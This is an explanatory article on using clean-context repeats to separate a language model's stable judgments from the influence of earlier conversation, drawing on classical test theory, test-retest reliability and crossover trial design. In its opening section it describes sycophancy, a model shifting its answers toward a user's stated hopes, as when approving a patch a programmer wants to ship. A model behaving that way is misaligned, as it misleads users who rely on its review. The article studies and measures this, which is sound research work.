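# Context resets in language model evaluation: separating stable judgments from the pull of earlier conversation

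## What does asking a model again in a clean context test?

A context reset is a control that researchers use when testing language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers take a question that a model answered during a conversation, ask the same model again without that conversation, and compare the answers. They do this to learn how much the answer depends on the question itself and how much on the earlier conversation. The *context* is all the text a model receives when it produces an answer, including instructions and earlier *turns*, which are individual messages from the user or the model.

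Suppose a programmer pastes a patch, a proposed change to a program's source code, into a chat and asks whether it is safe to merge. The patch changes how an online shop applies discount codes, and the model approves it. The conversation moves on to tests, variable names and documentation. During this, the programmer mentions that another part of the shop already rejects any discount larger than the price. She also says she is pleased with the patch and would like to ship it before lunch. Ten turns after the first approval, she asks the same question, and the model approves the patch again.

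She now has two approvals. Whether she has any more evidence than she had after one depends on why the model repeated itself.

The second approval of this patch may reflect a judgment the model would reach with no history, or the model may be continuing in line with its first approval, which is still in the context. *Commitment* is a model's tendency to keep to, or agree with, an answer it has already given in the same context. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studies a related effect under the name self-commitment, in which a model's answer to one question affects its answer to a different one. The model isn't told to be consistent in such a conversation; the earlier answer is "only present in context".

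The programmer also influences the model's answer, because she has made clear what she hopes to hear. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to shift its answers toward the views a user has expressed. Armstrong distinguishes it from self-commitment, which starts with the model's own words rather than with the user. Here both push the model toward approval, and repeating the question in a clean context is not enough on its own to separate their effects.

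The remark about discounts is another possible reason for the approval. If the patch's one weak spot was that a large discount could drive a price below zero, the remark removes that concern. A model that approves the patch for that reason is doing what a good reviewer would do, so this shouldn't count as undue influence, even though it also comes from the earlier conversation. Several of these explanations can be true at once. A model might lean toward approval anyway, and all the other reasons might make it lean further.

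Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code, its coding agent, advise programmers to have a second instance of the model review a finished change in a fresh context. The second instance sees the changed lines and the criteria, but not the reasoning that produced the change. The first instance has usually written the code itself, which is another source of bias besides the earlier conversation.

### How earlier turns reach the model

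A chat model's first approval can affect its second even if the model has no memory in the ordinary sense. The software around the model keeps a list of messages, each labeled by role: system (standing instructions), user, or assistant (the model). When the programmer sends a new message, the software adds it to the list and sends the model the whole list. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call Claude from their own programs, describes the interface as stateless for this reason. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless".

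A formatting rule called the chat template then turns the list into one long sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, special tokens typically mark where each message starts and who wrote it, and for many models the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model only continues this sequence, one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and this repeats until a token ends the message. The software then adds the finished reply to the list, so the reply becomes part of the input to every later turn.

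When the programmer repeats her question, the input contains the patch, her first question, the model's approval, the remark about discounts and her hope of shipping before lunch. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same as they were ten turns ago, so the earlier conversation can affect the second answer only through that text.

Some services now store the list of messages for the developer. Anthropic has a beta feature, message threads, that lets each request carry only the new messages, and OpenAI lets a developer link a request to a previous response by its identifier. The model still has to process the earlier messages, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input.

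The text can also include more than the user sees, because many recent models write out reasoning before they answer. Anthropic keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in the context by default on its newer models but strips it out on older ones. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude can build on that reasoning later if the developer's code sends it back. The programmer's second question may therefore reach the model together with the full argument for the first approval.

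Because the transcript is a list of messages, a researcher can edit it. Anthropic notes that earlier assistant turns don't have to come from Claude and that developers can supply synthetic ones. A researcher could show the model the same ten turns with the approval removed, or replaced with a rejection, and see whether the second answer changes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, however, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 fails by default if it alters earlier messages and then sends back the reasoning that followed them, so the researcher has to leave that reasoning out. Asking the question in a new conversation avoids this problem because there is no earlier reasoning to send.

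### Why one clean repeat is not enough

Suppose the programmer opens a new conversation, pastes in the patch, asks her question, and the model rejects it. The same model can give different answers to exactly the same input, so this single rejection doesn't show that the earlier conversation produced the second approval. The software usually picks each token by *sampling*, which means choosing at random according to the tokens' probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.7 is picked about seven times in ten. Each pick affects later ones, so two runs that first differ by one word can end in opposite verdicts.

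Developers have often been able to turn off random sampling by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Answers from commercial services still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to changes in server load (LLM stands for large language model). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one ranks first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the graphics processors as further causes, and describes how a rounding difference in the first few tokens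 can lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought. Some current models no longer offer the temperature setting. Anthropic, for example, tells developers to omit temperature and related parameters on Fable 5.2.

For a given question in a given context, then, a model has a distribution of answers, and any one answer is a draw from it. Let *p* be the probability that the model approves the patch in a clean context. Two independent draws agree with probability

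*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

At *p* = 0.8, two runs with no earlier conversation would agree with probability 0.68 and contradict each other nearly a third of the time. A single agreement is no more informative than a single disagreement. If the model approved the patch in half of all clean runs and in 95 percent of runs at the end of the conversation, the conversation would have a large effect, yet one answer from each condition would still match in half of all trials.

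The useful comparison is between how often the model approves at the end of the conversation and how often it approves in a clean context, each measured over many runs. If it approves 95 times in 100 in one and 80 times in 100 in the other, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. (Reliability theory calls the average over many independent repetitions a true score.) The runs must be independent, so asking a hundred times in the same chat would not work, because each answer becomes part of the context for the next. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, avoid this by saving a conversation at a chosen point and starting every follow-up question separately from that saved copy.

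Repeated sampling costs money, so researchers do not always do it. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 180 conversations, comparing one answer generated with the preceding conversation to one generated without it in each case. A difference in any one conversation may therefore be due to sampling alone. The rate of differences across all 180 is better evidence, but it needs to be compared with how often two answers from the *same* context differ.

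Sampling also affects the first approval. If the model had a 0.55 probability of approving the patch, it could almost as easily not have approved it. Unless the model expressed doubt in its reply or reasoning, the transcript doesn't show how close the judgment was, and later turns build on the approval as if it had been nearly certain. Commitment to the first answer can therefore turn an almost even judgment into an unbroken series of approvals.

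### What the reset takes away

A *clean context* holds the question and whatever the model needs to answer it, but none of the earlier conversation. A *context reset* is any operation meant to remove the influence of earlier turns; a full reset puts the question in a clean context. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), a study that interviews chat models as if they were psychotherapy clients, has a plain example. In one condition the whole transcript stayed available throughout the session, and in the other every question went into a new conversation without the questions and answers before it. (Chat products that save notes about a user between conversations make a full reset harder to get.)

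The second half of the definition of a clean context is harder to meet than the first, because people rarely end a conversation with a question that stands on its own. Tannenbaum gives the example of a user who states a goal, hears some options, adds a budget and finally asks, "Which one would you choose?" That question can't be answered without the earlier messages. Similarly, if the programmer's second question had been "Still happy with it?", a clean context would have to include the patch and say what "it" was. The researcher would then have changed both the wording and the history, and either change could explain a different answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the same self-contained question with and without the earlier conversation. Dutta and colleagues do this in their tighter comparisons, after a main comparison in which both wording and history varied.

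*Carryover* is the effect of one measurement or treatment on a later measurement. The term comes from experiments on people, and *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) applies it to how a conversation's history changes a model's answer to a repeated question. In the patch case, carryover includes the effect of the remark about discounts, which no one would want to remove for its own sake. *Conversational momentum* is the part of carryover that comes from earlier answers, pressure or tone rather than new information. It includes commitment and any effect of the programmer's eagerness. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower term, "conversational inertia", for models' tendency to imitate their own earlier responses as though these were worked examples.

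A full reset removes information and momentum together. To separate them a researcher needs a further condition, an *information-matched reset*, which is a clean context that restates the facts learned in the conversation but leaves out earlier answers, pressure and tone. Writing *p* with a label for the approval rate in each condition,

*p*(conversation) − *p*(clean) = [*p*(conversation) − *p*(matched)] + [*p*(matched) − *p*(clean)].

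The first bracket estimates momentum, and the second estimates the effect of the new facts. Suppose the model approves the patch in 60 percent of clean runs, in 85 percent of clean runs that include the fact that the shop rejects oversized discounts, and in 95 percent of runs at the end of the real conversation. Of the 35-point increase, 25 points come from the fact and 10 from momentum. These estimates depend on how accurately the new facts are restated in the clean context. A long discussion is harder to restate accurately than one sentence about discounts, and Tannenbaum notes that a summary can make an assistant's suggestion look like a settled fact.

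Momentum combines several influences. Dutta and colleagues call a fresh context a "composite reset" because it removes the user's pressure, the model's commitment to its own answer, the recency of that answer and the constraints of the ongoing discussion all at once. If the approval rate falls after a full reset, some of these influences contributed, but the reset doesn't show which. Identifying them requires the edited transcripts described above, with one influence changed at a time.

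None of this shows whether the patch is safe, and the programmer has to run the tests to find out. A model that misunderstands how the shop rounds prices may do so in every clean context, so its judgment can be stable even though it approves a faulty patch every time. A new context is "not automatically smarter", in the words of course slides from UT Austin, but it is useful because it is independent of what came before. A gap between the two rates doesn't show which answer is better either, since the conversation may have supplied the deciding fact. The clean question can also bias the answer. Anthropic cautions that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

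## What is a stable judgment in reliability theory?

The programmer's approval rate over many clean runs is an average of repeated measurements, which psychologists analyze with classical test theory. *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (Borsboom, 2003) traces this theory to a proposal by the economist Francis Edgeworth. In 1888 Edgeworth took the theory of errors, which astronomers used to reconcile differing observations of the same object, and applied it to the marking of student essays. He proposed treating the mean judgment of competent critics as the true judgment and each critic's departure from that mean as error. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave classical test theory its standard form in a 1968 textbook, and it remains the most common framework for estimating a test's reliability.

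Van der Ark, Emons and colleagues (2026), in *Bias and precision in true-score estimation*, state its definitions in current notation. Suppose that one person could take the same test again and again under identical circumstances. The scores would vary somewhat, and their distribution is the person's *propensity distribution*. The *true score*, τ, is the mean of that distribution, or the expected value of the observed score *X*:

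τ = E(*X*).

*Error* is whatever remains, *e* = *X* − τ, so that

*X* = τ + *e*.

Lord and Novick defined the true score as the average observed score, wherever that average lies, so the errors average zero by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. Borsboom opens his chapter on true scores with Philip Levy's 1969 remark: "Nothing, not even real data, can contradict classical test theory." Astronomers, by contrast, had to assume that their errors cancelled out around a planet's real position, and a badly aligned telescope would make that assumption false.

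If an approval of the patch is scored as 1 and a rejection as 0, a model that approves it in 80 percent of clean runs has a true score of 0.8. Each approval then has an error of +0.2 and each rejection an error of −0.8, and over many runs these errors average to zero. The propensity distribution can have any shape, and its mean may hide that shape. For example, a model that rates the patch 2 out of 10 in half of all runs and 8 in the other half has a true score of 5 but never gives that rating.

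A true score belongs to one respondent and one test, whereas *reliability* belongs to a group. In a school the group consists of pupils. When a model acts as a judge, the things it judges take the pupils' place and the model takes the examiner's, as Zhu (2026) explains in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Let *T* be the true score of a patch drawn at random from some collection. True scores and errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and reliability is the share of the total that comes from *T*:

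Var(*X*) = Var(*T*) + Var(*e*), and *r* = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*).

Reliability depends on the collection being rated as well as on the judge. Suppose a model rates patches with an error variance of 1. On a mixed collection whose true scores have a variance of 4, its reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. On a collection of nearly equal patches whose true scores have a variance of 0.25, its reliability drops to 0.2, even though its error variance is the same.

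Zhu found the same thing in real verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every item was known. A standard reliability coefficient, computed from one round of scoring, was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked just as unreliable. In simulations that held the error rate at the model's 4.72 percent, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

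For a single patch, Var(*T*) is zero, so *r* is too, even if the model approves the patch in 99 runs out of 100. The spread of a single judgment's propensity distribution shows how steady that judgment is, which van der Ark and colleagues treat as a question of precision. A reported "reliability of 0.9" describes a judge and a collection together, and it may not hold for any particular item in it.

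### Mr. Brown and the United Nations

All of these definitions rely on repeated measurements that nobody carries out. An astronomer can measure a planet's position a hundred times without affecting the planet, but a person who answers the same question a hundred times remembers earlier answers, learns from the test and gets tired. Because each answer depends on the ones before it and the person changes along the way, the answers aren't independent draws from one distribution, and their average need not equal the mean that the theory refers to.

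To get around this problem, Lord and Novick borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. Interviewers ask Mr. Brown whether he favors the United Nations. After each answer, they "'wash his brains' and ask him the same question again". Mr. Brown isn't sure how he feels, so he sometimes answers favorably and sometimes unfavorably. After many rounds, the proportion of favorable answers is an estimate of his true score.

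The story is more than an illustration, because it supplies the conditions under which the mathematics of probability applies to one person's answer. On the usual statistical view, a probability is a frequency in a long run of independent trials. Without the washing, Mr. Brown has no such long run, so "the probability that Mr. Brown answers yes" would not refer to anything. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, compare the story, which neither refutes nor supports anything, with Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies, which refuted Aristotle's theory of motion.

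Taken literally, the brainwashing must remove the effects of practice and fatigue as well as memory. Borsboom argues that it must even undo the passing of time, because researchers want to compare a person's true score on one date with their true score on another.

Borsboom then asks what could make Mr. Brown's answers differ if he is perfectly restored between rounds. If nothing else varies, the randomness comes from within Mr. Brown and remains unexplained. If everything may vary, he answers in the jungle, under water and while playing tennis, and the error term includes influences that no psychologist regards as random. Psychologists usually have in mind a narrower set of influences, such as a headache or the noise of children playing outside. But then the researcher has chosen which influences may vary, and so has decided what counts as error.

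### Erasing a model's memory

Repeating a question in a clean context actually carries out most of Lazarsfeld's thought experiment. No information passes from one round to the next, so there are no effects of practice, fatigue or memory to remove. Borsboom raised the puzzle of where the variation comes from, and for a model it comes from token sampling and rounding differences on the server.

Testing whether a model's judgment is stable takes more than opening a new chat. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to run the whole test in independent sessions through a developer interface, because consumer chat products may bring in saved memories or custom instructions. He suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or a stopping rule, such as continuing until the 95 percent confidence interval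 extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the mean on a five-point scale. Some research software stores a reply and returns it whenever it receives an identical request, so a researcher who overlooks this may mistake copies of one answer for perfect stability. Providers may also update a model without notice, so runs in the same study may come from different versions.

In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rated metaphors for qualities such as familiarity in two independent sessions. Ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 through the developer interface and at 0.66 to 0.91 through the ChatGPT website. The difference fits Lin's warning, though it could also come from hidden settings on the website.

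More recent models have given highly consistent scores across repeated runs under controlled conditions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Gemma-4-31b-it scored the messages of a group discussion in three runs with different random seeds, and the participants' total scores correlated at 0.93 across runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94 percent of items the same score in all three runs at temperature zero.

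Models do not always give repeatable judgments, however. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested somewhat older models on answers from MTBench, a set of open-ended chat questions. It measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Over three runs, Llama 3.1 scored 0.27, DeepSeek-R1 0.51 and Qwen 3 0.56. All three had higher self-agreement on two sets of text summaries. These coefficients depend on how much the rated items vary, so researchers can't use them to rank judges from different studies. They do show that researchers have to measure the noise separately for each model and task.

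In Lazarsfeld's procedure, the interviewers return Mr. Brown to his state just before the question, with his upbringing, his opinions and his memory of that morning's newspaper intact, whereas a clean context removes the whole conversation. Restarting from a saved copy of the conversation, as Dutta and colleagues do, is closer to Lazarsfeld's procedure. Repeated runs from that copy also give a propensity distribution, with its own true score. The programmer's model therefore has one true score for the patch in a clean context and another at the end of her conversation, and she can estimate both as precisely as her budget allows.

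### How memory inflates the test-retest correlation

Psychologists who can't wash brains often give the same people the same test twice and correlate the two sets of scores. The logic is simple if the second round is an independent repeat. Write the two scores as *X*₁ = *T* + *e*₁ and *X*₂ = *T* + *e*₂. The errors are unrelated to *T* and to each other, so the only thing the two scores share is *T*, and their covariance is Var(*T*). Both scores have the variance Var(*X*), and the correlation is

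Var(*T*) / Var(*X*) = *r*.

This is the test-retest estimate of reliability. Now let the respondents remember. Suppose that with probability *m* the second answer merely copies the first, and that otherwise it is an independent repeat. Suppose too that copying is equally likely for every item and every answer. When the answer is a copy, the two scores are the same number, and the covariance of a score with itself is its variance, Var(*X*). When the answer is an independent repeat, the covariance is *r* Var(*X*), as above. The two cases have the same means, so the overall covariance is their weighted average:

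*m* Var(*X*) + (1 − *m*) *r* Var(*X*).

Copying does not change how the second scores are distributed, so their variance is still Var(*X*). Dividing by it gives the correlation

*m* + (1 − *m*)*r* = *r* + *m*(1 − *r*).

With a true reliability of 0.5 and copying in 60 percent of cases, the correlation is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. A coefficient of 0.8 usually counts as "good" reliability, yet half of the variance in these scores is noise. Copying at the same rate would also raise simple agreement between two verdicts, from 68 to 87 percent at an approval rate of 0.8.

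*On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* (Groh, 2025) derives a formula of this form more generally, allowing the errors in the two rounds to correlate for any reason. If true scores stay constant, the test-retest correlation becomes *r* plus (1 − *r*) times the correlation between the errors. Copying is one possible cause of that error correlation, and produces one of size *m*. A respondent who leans toward the first answer without copying it would have a similar effect.

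Groh also considers a change in true scores between the two rounds, which lowers the correlation. If the errors are independent, the correlation is *r* multiplied by the correlation between the earlier and later true scores. A test with a reliability of 0.9 would show a correlation of only 0.72 if the true scores correlated at 0.8. A longer wait between rounds (a washout) gives memory time to fade but also gives people time to change. From a correlation of 0.8 alone, a psychologist can't tell whether the test has a reliability of 0.8 and no memory effects, has a reliability of 0.5 and a good deal of copying, or is an excellent test of something that drifts.

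With a model, clean repeats help to break this tie. They estimate *r* without memory and, as long as the provider leaves the model alone, without drift. If the researcher also asks about each item twice within one conversation and obtains a correlation *c*, the formula can be solved for the copying rate:

*m* = (*c* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

For *c* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, this gives 0.6. The result depends on the copying model being accurate. A remark between the two questions that supplied new facts about some patches would change their true scores. If a user's remark made the language model raise all its second ratings by the same amount, the correlation would stay the same, but comparing average ratings between the conditions would reveal the shift.

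### Does a true score describe anything real?

Many readers of the theory have misunderstood the word "true", and Borsboom spends much of his chapter on the confusion. In one of his examples, a procedure for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease detects 80 percent of the patients who have the disease and correctly clears 70 percent of those who don't, and all its mistakes come from random equipment failures. If a positive diagnosis counts as 1 and a negative one as 0, a patient with the disease has a true score of 0.8 and a patient without it has a true score of 0.3. The correct values are 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for those without it, so no patient's true score equals the correct value.

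A true score also doesn't have to correspond to any useful attribute. Borsboom invents a test that scores people on whether they want to be a military leader, whether they can solve an arithmetic problem and whether they are over six feet tall, then multiplies the total by the number of letters in their name. Everyone has a true score on this test, and the scores would probably be highly reliable.

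Borsboom concludes that classical test theory fits best with operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. On this view a person has a separate true score for every conceivable test, so two different intelligence tests cannot measure the same true score. The true score is then a disposition, like the fragility of a vase. A fragile vase would break if someone dropped it, and Mr. Brown's true score describes how he would answer over many rounds of brainwashing and time travel. Someone can drop the vase, but nobody can put Mr. Brown through those rounds, so Borsboom regards his true score as a fiction.

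Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, defend the true score as a "thought model". They grant that experiments on people can't check it, since even a person who repeats the same answer may be remembering it. They argue that the model still makes the correct and useful point that any measurement is liable to random error, and that rival models are no more realistic. They also accept that true scores vary with how a test is given, so they recommend giving it the same way every time.

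Ellis (2021), in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, is less satisfied with defining the true score as an average over imagined repetitions. A psychologist typically has one score per person, from one day, one place and one rater. The imagined repetitions might vary the day, the place, the rater or all of them, and each choice gives a different true score and a different reliability. With a single observation and no further assumptions, a researcher could even declare the reliability to be 1, and no data would contradict it. Ellis prefers to define the true score as an average over a known pool from which the researcher really draws. If an examiner has 1,000 questions and picks 40 at random each year, a student's true score is the average over all 1,000, and the 40 answers are a sample used to estimate it. His definition assumes that questions are drawn at random from a pool, which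 is rarely accurate for psychological tests. Generalizability theory extends the idea of sampling from a pool to raters, occasions and other conditions.

The parties later found some common ground in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, where Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) defend classical test theory as a general theory of measurement error. They count it as a strength that the theory doesn't assume a test's items measure the same attribute. They argue that whether a test score is worth having depends on how well it predicts events that matter in practice. This defense succeeds because it makes a more limited claim, one consistent with Borsboom's point that a true score isn't automatically the value of an attribute.

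### Is the clean average what the model thinks?

Part of Borsboom's objection doesn't apply when the respondent is a model. Mr. Brown's disposition concerns repetitions that can't take place, but the programmer can run her question a thousand times. Ellis's complaint about single observations doesn't apply either, for the same reason. The clean approval rate is a real and measurable disposition of a particular model version, given a particular text and settings.

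A true score is still tied to the measuring procedure, and this matters in practice for models. Lin cites 2025 work in which moral judgments changed considerably when "Case 1" became "(A)" in the prompt, and other work in which models agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". A model could give each of these answers in every clean run, so its true scores would be steady even though its two claims about its personality contradict each other. Repeating one prompt cannot reveal this because, as Zhu points out, it holds the wording fixed and measures only sampling noise.

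A researcher who wants to make a claim about how the model judges the patch, rather than how it answers one question about it, therefore needs something like Ellis's pool. The researcher would write a range of equivalent questions, vary the order and labels of the options, and average the results over a sample of these versions. If the approval rate stays near 0.8 across the versions, that supports the broader claim. If it ranges from 0.3 to 1, the original 0.8 describes only the model's response to one wording.

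Even this wider average can be wrong about the patch. In Zhu's experiment, Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4 percent of the checklist items that an answer did not contain and rejected only 0.1 percent of those it did. Averaging does not remove an error this one-sided, so it becomes part of the true score. Another judge may also have quite different true scores. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Haiku 4.5 repeated its own scores almost perfectly, but its agreement with a second model had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.63. AI evaluators often don't distinguish an average from the attribute it is supposed to measure. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, argues that most of them implicitly follow classical test theory and treat a model's average performance on a set of questions as its capability.

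Lin's advice on naming would prevent some of this. He recommends that researchers name a measure after the behavior it records and use the human word only after showing that the measure captures the same thing. In his worked example, he writes "self-referential response consistency" where others might write "LLM selfhood". By that standard, the programmer has found a clean-context approval rate of 0.8, and "the model thinks the patch is safe" is an interpretation that needs further evidence.

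In reliability theory, a model has one true score in a clean context and another at the end of a long conversation, and both satisfy the definition equally well. In a passage that Ellis quotes, Lord and Novick imagine testing people in good light and in bad light. Each person has one true score for good light, another for bad light and a third for a random mixture of the two. All three satisfy the definition equally well. A tester may well prefer the scores from good light, but that preference depends on the test's purpose, as does a preference for scores from a clean context.

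## How do clinical studies keep one rating from affecting the next?

Clinical researchers often need to measure the same patient twice, but they can't return the patient to an earlier state. Suppose they want to compare two hay fever tablets, A and B. If they give A to one group and B to another, large differences between people may hide a modest difference between the tablets. If every patient takes both tablets, the researchers can compare each patient's two scores. But some of the first tablet's effect may remain when the patient takes the second.

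In a two-period crossover trial, researchers randomly assign half the patients to take A then B, and the other half to take B then A. They use both orders because conditions change over time. If everyone in an allergy trial took A first and the pollen season ended halfway through, B would look more effective than it was. Koner (2024), in *A scientific review on advances in statistical methods for crossover design*, calls this AB/BA arrangement the most widely used crossover design. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover trial can in theory match the precision of a trial with separate groups using half as many patients. It often needs even fewer, because one person's scores usually vary less than the scores of different people.

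### How carryover biases the estimate

The standard model treats each score as a sum:

*Y* = μ + *s* + π + *t* + λ + *e*.

Here μ is the overall average, *s* is how far this patient differs from it, π is the effect of the period, *t* is the effect of the current treatment, λ is the carryover from the previous treatment, and *e* is random error. Nothing precedes the first period, so λ appears only in the second. The average scores are then:

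| Order | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | μ + π₁ + *t*(A) | μ + π₂ + *t*(B) + λ(A) |
| B then A | μ + π₁ + *t*(B) | μ + π₂ + *t*(A) + λ(B) |

To estimate how much better A is than B, the researchers subtract each patient's score on B from the same patient's score on A. On average this gives

A then B: *t*(A) − *t*(B) − λ(A) + π₁ − π₂,

B then A: *t*(A) − *t*(B) + λ(B) + π₂ − π₁.

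The usual estimate is the mean of these two lines. The period effects cancel, which leaves

estimate = [*t*(A) − *t*(B)] − ½[λ(A) − λ(B)].

The estimate equals the true treatment difference minus half the difference in carryover. Suppose drug A improves scores by 10 points more than placebo B, and 6 points of that benefit persist into the next period. If there are no period effects, patients who take the placebo first show the full 10-point advantage. Patients who take the drug first show an advantage of only 4, because the drug is still helping them while they take the placebo. The estimate is the average of the two, which is 7. Adding patients would make the estimate more precise, but it would still center on 7 instead of the true difference of 10.

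Carryover doesn't bias this comparison if it is the same for both treatments. If A and B each had a carryover of 6 points, the formula would still give the correct answer of 10.

### Why testing for carryover backfires

A *washout* is a waiting period between treatments, meant to let the effect of the first fade. Researchers set its length from what they know about how long the drugs act. If patients can't go without treatment, researchers can take measurements late in the second period, when the earlier drug should have stopped working. With or without a washout, the usual analysis assumes that the first treatment no longer has any effect by the second measurement, as the statistician Stephen Senn explains in *Testing Times* (2020).

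In 1965 James Grizzle proposed that researchers test this assumption before relying on it. They average each patient's two scores and compare the averages between the two groups. Every patient has had both treatments, one in each period, so apart from chance the groups should differ only if A and B leave different amounts of carryover. If the averages don't differ significantly, the researchers use the usual crossover estimate. If they do, the researchers discard the second period and compare the two groups' first-period scores, which no earlier treatment can have affected. The carryover test has little power because it compares different people, so researchers generally ran it at the 10 percent significance level instead of 5 percent.

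This two-stage procedure became standard textbook advice. In 1989 Peter Freeman analyzed its two stages together and showed that it produces too many false positives, even when neither treatment leaves any carryover.

Suppose that randomization happens to put more of the severely ill patients into the group that takes A first. That group's averages over both periods will be worse, and the researchers will mistake the imbalance for carryover. They will then use only the first-period scores, where the same imbalance makes A look worse than B. The imbalance would not have affected the estimate they abandoned, because that estimate compares each patient's own scores on A and B.

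The carryover test and the first-period comparison share much of their data. If a patient's two scores have equal variances and correlate at ρ, the two statistics correlate at √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.92 when ρ is 0.7. Senn found the same correlation when he simulated 1,000 trials of 24 patients each, with no carryover and no difference between the treatments. A test at the 5 percent level should give a false positive in about 50 of these trials. The usual crossover test gave 50, and the first-period comparison gave 53 when it was used in every trial. The two-stage procedure, which switches to the first-period comparison when the carryover test is significant, gave 91. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and the first-period comparison gave a false positive in 48 of those.

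In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, Senn compares the carryover test to medical screening, where no statistician would accept a physician's assurance that a program must be beneficial without asking how often the test errs. He writes that "Statistical manipulation is not the cure for carry-over" and concludes that the only defense is an adequate washout, whose length must be based on biology and pharmacology.

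Senn complains in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure* (2022) that some researchers still choose their analysis by a carryover test. The DONIPAD study, *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, gave a dementia drug to patients with a form of Alzheimer's disease. The investigators compared scores taken just before each treatment period. They found signs of carryover on a calculation test and used only the first period for it, but they found none on a letter-cancellation test and used both periods. Senn's review *The AB/BA crossover* says such baseline scores do not solve the problem and concludes that any rational analysis will depend on assumptions about carryover.

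Even when carryover is real, discarding the second period can be the worse choice. *Using the maximum test statistic in the two-period crossover clinical trial* (Willan) cites a result that the crossover analysis has more power than an analysis of the first period alone if the carryover, as a proportion of the treatment effect, is below 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.7 this limit is about 1.2, and in the example above the proportion is only 0.6. The crossover analysis would therefore be more likely to detect that A beats B, though it would put the advantage at 7 points. The researchers would have needed a longer washout to get an estimate that was both precise and correct.

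### Raters who remember

Carryover can also come from the rater's memory, which is closer to the case of a model that reviews the same patch twice. A radiologist who looks for a tumor in two versions of a scan may find it more easily the second time because she remembers where it was.

Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, examined how radiology researchers try to keep memory of one reading from affecting the next. Of 110 experiments, 68 had designs that memory could have affected. In 22 of these, the researchers counterbalanced the order, so about half the readers saw version A first and the rest saw version B first. In 15, they showed at least one version in the same position to everyone, which can favor whatever comes later. The researchers left a gap between readings in 46 of the experiments, and the median gap was 14 days.

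Counterbalancing works here as it does with tablets, and has the same weakness. It removes the effect of memory from the comparison only if remembering version A helps with version B as much as remembering B helps with A. If a tumor is obvious in one version and faint in the other, remembering one will probably help more than remembering the other.

Haygood and colleagues cite experiments in which readers recognized images slightly better than chance after gaps of minutes to a few days, but had no conscious memory of them after 50 days. The typical gap of two weeks is much shorter than 50 days.

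More recently, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, asked radiologists to interpret ten chest X-rays each, supposedly to try out a reporting tool. At least a day later, typically after about 35 hours, each radiologist saw new X-rays of six of the same patients mixed with X-rays of six strangers. The 33 radiologists in the main analysis recognized 50 percent of the repeat patients but also mistook 20 percent of the strangers for repeat patients. Identical images might have been easier to recognize. Recognition is also only a rough guide to bias, since a reader may recognize an X-ray and still judge it afresh, or be influenced by an earlier reading without recalling it.

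With little to guide them, researchers choose very different gaps between readings. Pathologists who compare glass slides with digital images wait from a few days to many months, according to *Validation of digital microscopy*. That review also recommends giving the pathologist the same tissue sections, staining and patient information each time, which is the principle behind an information-matched reset. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, neuroradiologists looked for bleeding on scans in a bright room and, more than six months later, in a normal dim one. A gap that long should keep memory of the first reading from affecting the second, but because the dim room always came second, anything else that changed in those months could also explain a difference between the readings.

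In depression trials, the visit number can affect a rating. Patients need a minimum severity score to enter, and clinics want to enroll them. Rho's *Why Depression Studies So Often Fail*, a commentary from a company that runs clinical trials, describes how raters push borderline scores over the threshold at the entry visit. At the next visit nobody has a reason to inflate the scores, so they fall back toward their true values. Raters and patients also expect some improvement by then. Both effects make patients on placebo seem to get better.

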